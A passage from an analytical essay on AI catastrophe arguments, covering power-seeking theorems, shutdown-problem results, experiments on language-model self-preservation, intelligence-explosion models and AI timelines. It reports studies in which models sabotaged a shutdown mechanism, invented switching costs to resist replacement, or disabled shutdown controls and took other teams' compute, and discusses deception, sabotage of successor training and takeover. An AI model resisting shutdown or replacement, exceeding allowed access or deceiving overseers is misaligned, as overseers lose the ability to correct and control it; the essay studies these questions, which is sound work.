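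Bales and colleagues note that Gallow's negative results assume desires drawn at random from all possible ones, which is not how anyone trains an AI. That reply doesn't help either side much, because real training could make power-seeking either rarer or more common than a random draw would. *The Veto Variable* avoids the assumption by using premises about an agent's persistence to derive an incentive to escape human override. It concedes, though, that this gives only the direction of the incentive and not its size, which isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. In the coffee robot example, *pV* can be positive without being larger than *c* + *w*.

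The best-known attempt to prove convergence mathematically is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best available plan. In a simplified case, shutdown leaves the agent in one state forever, while staying on lets it reach any of nine other states and remain there. If ten different rewards are assigned to these ten states in every possible order, the highest reward falls on shutdown in only a tenth of the orderings, so a patient agent will avoid shutdown in the other nine tenths. In general, if the futures open to an agent after one choice include a copy of those open after another, at least as many orderings favour the first choice as the second.

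The theorem is correct, but it concerns optimal plans and possible rewards. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and trained systems don't follow optimal plans. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do under most rearrangements of those values.

Thorstad also gives a counterexample. Replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most orderings favour going there, so people could neutralize a dangerous agent by giving it a large enough Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see those states as much the same, but that would make the number of states a poor guide to behaviour in the original case too. And even if agents do avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow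 that they would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems in the paper suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so sets them back. Some would try to get it pressed, which is the opposite of self-preservation. The theorems therefore support Bengio's claim that reliable control is hard to engineer more than any claim that AI systems will want to survive.

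Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it predicts much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without some knowledge of its final goals. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom similarly restricted his claim about resource acquisition, which is awkward for scientists who keep the power-seeking premise but leave out a decisive strategic advantage.

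### Experiments on self-preservation

In 2025 researchers reported that language models doing simple maths tasks often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that, in a follow-up analysis, ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt's wording could explain much of the sabotage. In later experiments, researchers have tried to distinguish behaviour that comes from a motive from behaviour that is a response to the prompt.

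Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' recommendations changed with their assigned role, instead of asking them whether they want to survive. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same performance figures, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when assigned that role, but replacing it when assigned the role of successor.

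The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models in the old system's role often invented switching costs that they dismissed in the successor's role. The effect was at least partly systematic. When the researchers asked for a neutral opinion, it generally matched the successor's verdicts, but in the most biased models it often differed from the old system's.

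It is still hard to read this as a drive to survive, because the models may be arguing for the role they were assigned, as a barrister argues for a client. One Qwen model's rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% when the prompt told it to accept replacement. Longer reasoning also reduced the bias in the models where the researchers varied its length. If the models were working out that survival serves their goals, more reasoning should arguably have increased the bias, though some models may have realized that they were in a test. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure does not capture underlying motivations.

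Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks. In one, for example, the model had to preserve a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's computing credits. Each task also had eight versions, which varied one condition at a time, and every model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

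Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling models that the stakes were critical made no difference, and adding existential language made almost none. Models took the permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task than when it did. This is fairly good evidence that usefulness matters, as we would expect from goal realization. It is not evidence of a general wish to survive, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

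Motive and prompt are less clearly opposed than the dispute suggests. The coffee robot's only motive is the errand someone gave it, so a model that resists shutdown only to finish its assigned task is behaving as Russell predicted. The sensitivity to prompts does show that instructions can supply some of the missing *w*. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. This gives some support to LeCun's view that designers can add safeguards, but the remaining four cases are a problem if a single failure could be catastrophic.

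In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of behaviours that could lead to loss of control. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible to test realistically without taking irresponsible risks.

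## Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The scientists have consistently included power-seeking in their case, but they left out the intelligence explosion and later brought it back. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023 omit it, and the 2024 *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues mentions it only in passing. In September 2026, seven of that paper's coauthors, including Hinton and Bengio, helped write a paper devoted to the intelligence explosion.

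### The classical loop

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but this doesn't show that the process would continue, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. He asserted without supporting argument that an explosion would "unquestionably" result.

In 2013 Yudkowsky described three ways the process could go, one for each range of *k*, the multiplication factor in a nuclear pile.

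- With *k* below 1, there is a "fizzle". Most problems need exponentially more computing power for each further step, so a million copies of John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one.
- With *k* just above 1, there is a "combustion". AI gradually takes over more of the world's research, and the economy moves to a faster rate of exponential growth. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
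- With *k* far above 1, there is an explosion. Human beings never managed to reinvest the gains from farming or science in bigger or faster brains, but an AI could, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

The pile also shows that *k* alone does not determine how fast output grows. The first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it depended on a small share of neutrons that are released late. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same *k*.

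The earlier essay *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) predicted that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, would either peter out quickly or accelerate explosively ("FOOM"). Yudkowsky thought growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely because it would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. One commenter replied that a working AI's code would probably be short and already well optimized, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections that it could not easily reorganize. The commenter added that such an AI might still build a better successor but might not be able to improve itself. This description fits neural networks, and the scientists now defend the version of the loop in which an AI builds a better successor.

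Bostrom's version calculates the rate at which a system's intelligence grows by dividing optimization power by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system. The case for a rapid takeoff depends on recalcitrance staying low. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from Katja Grace's 2014 reading group, lists reasons it might. A project could buy more hardware, a machine that had learned to read could absorb the whole internet, and a last missing insight might arrive when everything else was ready. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff would likely last months or years, or be even faster.

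Grace was unconvinced, because an AI would presumably have read most of the internet on its way to human level and its builders would already be using plenty of hardware. Grace also argued that many projects attract extra effort without coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs. To illustrate Bostrom's crossover, Grace imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the change saves 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. The point about the internet has held up well, since developers trained language models on much of it long before those models reached human level. The comparison with Google has held up less well, because AI now does far more of an AI company's work than a search engine does.

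### The version of September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Of the 22 authors, Bengio, Hinton, Dawn Song, Jeff Clune, Sheila McIlraith, Philip Torr and Sören Mindermann also wrote the *Science* paper. The newcomers include Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion*, reports that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

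The premise came back partly from outside machine learning. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the paper, had already published a study of software-driven intelligence explosions in 2025, and the first work in the paper's reference list is Good's. Still, Hinton and Bengio put their names to a long argument for the premise.

In this mechanism, AI systems first enlarge the effective research workforce by doing more research tasks, faster and better than people. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, meaning algorithms, data, code and research methods, because a company can use a software improvement in its own research almost immediately, while new chips can take years of manufacturing and construction.

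They estimate the size of the workforce by division. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. That gives

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5\times10^{5}} = 2\times10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers, and the authors allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, which could easily be wrong. But a system that cost a hundred times as much would still leave OpenAI with the equivalent of 200,000 researchers.

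The workforce could then grow without new chips. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of that decline came from better hardware, but if it had all come from better software, the same chips could run a hundred times as many automated researchers after between eight months and two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

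### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the clearest figures. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

OpenAI gives fewer figures. It reports that nearly every part of the company uses AI assistance, and that agents help train, evaluate and secure its future models. But GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that the company's experienced staff can complete in hours or days. Elsewhere, Clune and others built an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine learning workshop, though workshops can have laxer standards than main conferences.

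The 26% figure matters more than the 80%, because much of the research is not coding. Even so, it implies only a modest acceleration. Suppose that AI did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before. Research would then go

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. At 80% of all research work the same formula gives five times, and at 99% a hundred times. (It ignores the chance to move people onto the tasks that remain, so it is too pessimistic about partial automation.) Most of the effect therefore comes near the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks. Chan and colleagues accept that the productivity gains so far are too small to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

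They also extrapolate from the organization METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, in terms of the time a human expert would need. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continued, AI would complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a reason for caution about this measure, which behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. That average can go to infinity when a system becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task, even if the system still lacks creativity or the ability to keep learning.

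### Returns to research effort

Diminishing returns are the first of four frictions that Chan and colleagues consider, and the only one for which they give a number. In chip-making, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. An automated workforce would make up for this only if it grew quickly enough.

Their model, a standard one in the economics of innovation, relates the quality of AI software, *A*, to the amount of research labour, *E*:

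$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ measures how much progress rises with more labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour on the same chips, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting gives the growth rate of software, which is what "the pace of progress" means here:

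$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds more labour than the next one requires, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and below 1 it fades.

Take *r* = 1.5 with λ = 1, so that β is two thirds. The pace then rises as the cube root of the software level, and a tenfold pace requires a thousandfold gain. By that point a given number of researchers make only a hundredth of the percentage progress they once did. But there are a thousand times as many of them, so the pace is ten times higher. If software now improves sixfold a year, the time needed is

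$$t = \frac{3}{\ln 6}\left(1-1000^{-1/3}\right) \approx 1.5 \text{ years}$$

The first tenfold gain takes about eleven months and the remaining hundredfold about seven. At a constant pace, the whole thousandfold gain would take nearly four years.

The paper's supplementary materials calculate almost the same length of time in a different way. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then raises the pace by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold pace needs about 8.5 doublings, a gain of roughly 370-fold, which they calculate would take about 17 months from a starting doubling time of 4.5 months. At that pace, a year's progress at today's rate would take five weeks. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, but the gain required depends on the difference between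 λ and β, so the cube root holds only when λ is 1.

With *r* = 0.8 and λ still 1, progress slows. After a thousandfold gain, which takes ten years, ideas are more than five thousand times harder to find but the workforce is only a thousand times larger, so the pace is down to about 18% of its starting level. All these calculations begin at today's pace and leave out any jump when millions of automated researchers take over from thousands of people. Such a jump could happen even with *r* below 1, although the extra speed would then fade.

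The available estimates don't rule out an *r* below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates the paper uses, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in the three areas, but two of their three 90% intervals extend below 1, one as far as 0.38. They measured research labour by counting authors on published papers. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low.

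A λ of 1.40 is a little suspicious. It means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, even though they would duplicate each other's work, according to the paper's own discussion of frictions. By the paper's method, lowering λ to 1 while keeping *r* the same would lengthen the 17 months to about 23. The forecast therefore doesn't depend heavily on λ, as long as *r* really is above 1.

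### Chips, data, stubborn tasks and waiting

The evidence on the other three frictions is thinner. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and automated researchers might get better at this.

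Chan and colleagues discuss data as well as computing power. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Developers have responded by having models attempt mathematics and coding problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change some code and soon see whether it runs better. It suits biology less well because experiments are slow and noisy. An explosion might therefore be very uneven, with AI far ahead of people in mathematics and hacking long before it is ahead in everything. Chan and colleagues say this would give society more time.

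Bostrom expected an AI to improve quickly by reading the internet and buying hardware. In the 2026 version of the argument, data and hardware instead slow progress, because unused internet text is running out and the stock of chips stays roughly constant.

The third friction is that some tasks resist automation. A theoretical model by Davidson, Anton Korinek and two other economists shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such tasks. This indirectly supports an explosion driven by software alone, but two of the four also co-wrote the paper. There are no data on which tasks would remain unautomated.

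Finally, some steps take time, such as training a leading model, which can take three months or more. Developers can keep improving a model after training, and more efficient training would shorten the run, but the paper has no direct evidence on how much either can achieve.

### How explosive it could get

If the cube-root example is taken literally, software quality becomes infinite after about 1.7 years, two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Nobody in the field seems to expect this, and Chan and colleagues say their model breaks down in the limit. Ord asks what kind of growth remains in a more realistic model. The answer depends on how long it takes to go around the loop once, which Ord calls the generation time.

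The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but an AI company improves its models in steps, each of which adds a finite amount. If steps have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so quality can't become infinite in that time, however much each step adds. Quality can become infinite by a definite date only if the steps shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. In an example Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, computing speed doubles in two years, and the faster machines then do the research for the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

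Ord finds this very unlikely in practice. Redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, but improving its initial training takes months, and replacing current chip-printing technology would take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slow loops also progressed.

At ten times today's pace, software in Chan and colleagues' example would double about every two weeks, so nearly seven doublings would pass during a three-month training run. If every gain had to wait for a new run, each model would have to be about a hundred times better than its predecessor. Reaching the tenfold pace would therefore require either much shorter runs or getting most of the gains from changes that don't need a new run.

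In Ord's preferred sequence, growth is exponential at human speed at first, and its rate climbs as AI takes over the research and the loop shortens. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it eventually levels off. This is closer to Yudkowsky's combustion than to FOOM. It also widens the keyhole, because in Ord's model rapid growth that never heads for infinity is the normal result and needs no finely tuned law of diminishing returns. This is not very reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade of progress.

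Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an unlimited explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% can continue in the same pattern indefinitely without reaching infinity, even though it looks like the start of such an explosion. Measurements of *r* are still some evidence, but Ord would also track generation times and suggests that governments might make companies report them.

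Chan and colleagues likewise want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is progressing. Enrico Fermi calculated beforehand that his Chicago pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that there is no comparable calculation for AI, and the measurements published so far do not provide one.

### What changed between the two versions

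In the 2008 version one program rewrites itself, while in the 2026 version a company's whole research organization improves its products, with AI doing more and more of the work. Yudkowsky had already moved closer to the newer version by 2013, when he used "agency" to include well-coordinated groups and asked whether a global population of AIs could start a self-sustaining cycle of improvement. But the newer version doesn't need instrumental convergence to explain how the cycle starts, since the companies are openly trying to automate their own research.

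The difference in speed is also easy to exaggerate. Classical writers discussed takeoffs lasting hours, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the process Yudkowsky expects as taking anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. In Bostrom's illustration, capacity rises a thousandfold in just under 18 months after the crossover, almost exactly as in the cube-root example. The match is partly a coincidence, since Bostrom chose his numbers for illustration. The scientists have given up the fastest part of the classical range, in which a laboratory might notice nothing until the takeoff was over.

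Chan and colleagues are also less confident than Good, who thought the explosion beyond question, and Bostrom, who thought a fairly rapid takeoff likely. They say only that there is a coherent pathway to an intelligence explosion, consistent with the evidence so far. Some of them may privately think it more likely, but "possible" may have been the strongest word that all 22 authors, several of them employed by AI companies, would accept.

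The premise also has a different role in the 2026 paper. Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage depends on it, whereas in the paper an explosion worsens dangers that exist without it. One reason is that defences may not speed up as much as threats do. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Human oversight could weaken too, because people who no longer do the research lose the chance to spot problems in it, and eventually the skill. A misaligned system could then sabotage the training of its successors. According to the paper, an explosion could also erode the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another.

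They also mention offsetting effects. AI could speed up safety research, and laboratory experiments and supply chains would slow progress in the physical world.

### Three objections

François Chollet, an AI researcher, attacked the classical version in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that no single brain designs anything smarter than itself, because invention is the work of a whole civilization. Science already uses its own results to make further progress, yet it seems to advance at a roughly steady rate while the effort put into it grows exponentially.

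The first half of Chollet's argument counts against a lone program, but much less against an organization with the equivalent of millions of researchers and access to everything people have written. The second half depends on how one measures progress. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly when measured by Elo rating, the usual scale for chess players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A better point about measurement, which Ord takes from a 2019 paper by Chollet, is that intelligence may be the ability to learn new skills efficiently. If so, a gain in computing efficiency could multiply the number of automated researchers without making any of them more intelligent. Ord grants that current models describe an explosion of labour, and treats them as a lower bound on what could happen if AI also improved its own intelligence.

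Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks slow any process with many parts, and that physical limits eventually stop growth. He concludes that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs strong evidence for it. He also doubts that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree just because power is useful for many goals.

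Chan and colleagues accept all three of those obstacles. In the example with *r* at 1.5, ideas get harder to find throughout, but progress still accelerates because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. They also agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1. Their claim is more modest than the one Thorstad criticizes, since a tenfold pace requires a software gain of a few hundredfold to a thousandfold, well short of unlimited growth. But nobody has shown that such a large gain is possible on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable there.

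In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas object to the picture of a single godlike mind. They regard intelligence as social and expect the next leap to come from large numbers of AI agents and people working together. Their view conflicts seriously with Yudkowsky's in 2008, but hardly at all with that of Chan and colleagues, whose automated workforce already consists of many agents. The remaining dispute is over what share of the participants will be human. If AI agents keep needing people to set problems and judge results, human working speed will limit the self-improvement loop, and Anthropic's 26% would have to rise a long way before that limit disappeared.

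## Early arrival of advanced AI in place of a fast takeoff

Before the September 2026 paper, the concerned scientists mostly warned of catastrophe without relying on an intelligence explosion. They stressed that advanced AI might arrive within years or a couple of decades, leaving society little time to prepare. People often confuse this with the similar-sounding classical claim about speed, but an early date can support only part of the argument that a fast takeoff supported.

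### When, how fast, and whether in jumps

A short timeline can come with a slow takeoff. For example, AI might reach human level in 2030 and then improve steadily for ten years before it becomes superintelligent. A long timeline can also come with a very fast takeoff, as it would if AI reached human level in 2060 and became superintelligent a week later.

Counting from the end of 2026, the 2060 case leaves about 33 years before superintelligence, and the 2030 case about 13. But in the 2060 case, nearly all of that time passes before anyone has a human-level system to study. In the 2030 case, people have only three years to prepare for human-level AI, but then ten years to watch such systems fail, repair them and write rules for them. The 2060 case looks safer if researchers can solve the problem in theory beforehand, while the 2030 case looks safer if they learn mainly by experimenting on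 systems close to the dangerous ones.

Progress can be extremely fast without being discontinuous. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls progress discontinuous if AI's abilities, or the rate at which they grow, suddenly step up. In Ray Solomonoff's example of ever shorter doublings, the last week before the four-year limit contains more growth than all the time before it. But computing speed has already doubled almost eight times by the start of that week, a gain of about 200-fold, so anyone watching would have had years of notice.

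Most technologies improve gradually because they combine many small inventions and still work passably when some are missing. The essay's example is guns, which started out worse than weapons like the crossbow and got better over centuries. Powered flight came more suddenly, partly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons came suddenly because a chain reaction needs every part in place. Many people are working on AI, so anyone who expects a jump has to argue that intelligence has a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction.

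### What a fast takeoff does in the classical argument

A sudden, fast takeoff does four jobs for the classical authors:

- It removes trial and error, because no nearly superintelligent systems exist for long enough to learn from.
- It makes the treacherous turn plausible.
- It lets one system outrun all the others.
- It leaves people no time to respond.

A short timeline has only the last of these effects, and it shortens the time before advanced AI appears, rather than the time afterwards as a fast takeoff does. A parliament that needs five years to pass a law would have too little time in either case.

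In the 2024 *Science* paper, competition is much of the reason developers may not fix faults in time. They may see a fault, but a company that stops to fix it can lose to one that doesn't, and a faulty system can still be useful enough to sell. Paul Christiano adds a technical reason, as summarized by the podcaster Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. He thinks better grading of AI systems' work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Trial and error would then fix today's faults without preparing anyone for later ones. The claim that people may fail to learn in time is weaker than the classical authors' claim that they would have no chance to learn.

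Without a sudden jump in capability, the treacherous turn has less support. Bengio and his colleagues keep it because of an AI's incentive to look harmless. The old objection still applies, since systems that improve gradually should be caught deceiving people before such a turn succeeds, and some have been. Defenders can answer that catching a system helps only if developers remove the cause of its deception. Training that only penalizes the deception evaluators notice could leave the kind they miss. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how training works, and the early arrival of advanced AI does not support it.

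Nothing in the scientists' usual version makes one system outrun the rest. They describe a loss of control to many systems instead.

### How the dates moved

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. That month he tweeted a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Bengio also shortened his estimate. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI, which researchers had thought was decades or even centuries away, could come within years or decades. Both men were reacting to systems such as ChatGPT, which did far more than they had expected.

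The *Science* paper gave a similar range, this decade or the next. None of these dates depended on AI improving itself, so someone who dismissed the intelligence explosion could have accepted all of them. Field reports that Hinton revised his estimate again in November 2026, conceding in Toronto that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

In the scientists' version of the argument, the danger comes from bad goals, power-seeking and competition. An early arrival date explains why people should act now, but it doesn't create the danger, since harmless technologies can arrive early too.

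### Christiano on gradual takeoff

In 2018, Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

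The argument is that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world. Companies would therefore build and sell the worse version first. He expected years, rather than months or decades, between AI that could produce 50% annual economic growth and AI that could produce 100%. Self-improvement alone doesn't defeat the argument, because weaker systems would also speed up AI research, though by less.

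The obvious counterexample is human evolution, where fairly small changes to the brain separated people from chimpanzees and had enormous effects. Christiano thinks the analogy is weak because evolution selected for reproductive fitness and only occasionally for intelligence, while AI companies try to make every version useful. His reply is decent, but a company can aim at usefulness for years and still stumble on an ability suddenly. He allowed for this, giving a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

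In a gradual takeoff, AI speeds up research well before it reaches human level, so it should get there sooner than if all the acceleration came afterwards. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* draws this conclusion while holding the difficulty of the research fixed. But some people expect gradual progress because they think the research is hard, and that difficulty would push the date back.

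Gradualism never implied that there was plenty of time. Christiano said in an interview that nearly everyone in AI safety agreed progress would be explosive by the time AI reached human level. They disagreed about what the world would look like before then.

### His warning of November 2026

Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by saying that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a takeover, as he uses the term, AI systems would pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hopes that governments will lower the risk by slowing development.

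An OpenAI board member told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone was more like 10% than 1%. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

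Christiano, the scientist who did most to argue that catastrophe doesn't require a sudden jump, now combines an early date with a fast takeoff, though he still doesn't rely on a jump. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote that "rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" could very soon bring an irreversible loss of control. He told Patel that people would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion.

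His recommendations depend partly on the speed of AI progress. He thinks AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, because a company that slowed down halfway through an intelligence explosion could lose its methods to a rival that kept going. Fixing security might take six to twelve months, which by his own estimate could be all the time available.

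His 2018 prediction could still come true. If world output grew 3% a year in 2026 and 2027, 30% in 2028 and 45% in 2029, it would roughly double over those four years without doubling in any one of them. But AI systems could take control before any of that growth appeared in the statistics, so an economically gradual takeoff could still feel sudden to the people trying to stay in charge.

### What METR measures

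The most cited evidence on dates comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR pays people to do the tasks, runs AI systems on the same ones, and fits a curve that amounts to

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

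*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the old pace, they would have reached about seven hours.

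A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is a little over six doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach that length around October 2028, and at seven months per doubling, in mid-2030. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that differences between the people METR timed could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by about four months at the faster rate.

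Whether the tasks resemble research is more doubtful. Those in METR's regular measurements mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what an experienced employee would. METR's November tests included tasks that take more judgment, and models did worse on them. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

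Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, the forecast would be off by about five doublings, or only 18 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct it.

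### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 10–20% over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. Erdil said this was his main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano.

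They disagree about the date because they disagree about the takeoff. In 2023 a scientist could shorten a timeline just because language models were better than expected. The shortest timelines of late 2026 depend on AI speeding up its own development, so they are no longer an alternative to the intelligence explosion, and anyone who doubts the explosion will doubt them too. Erdil's figure is still worrying, though, and both men think society needs a plan it doesn't have.

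### Exposure to the calendar

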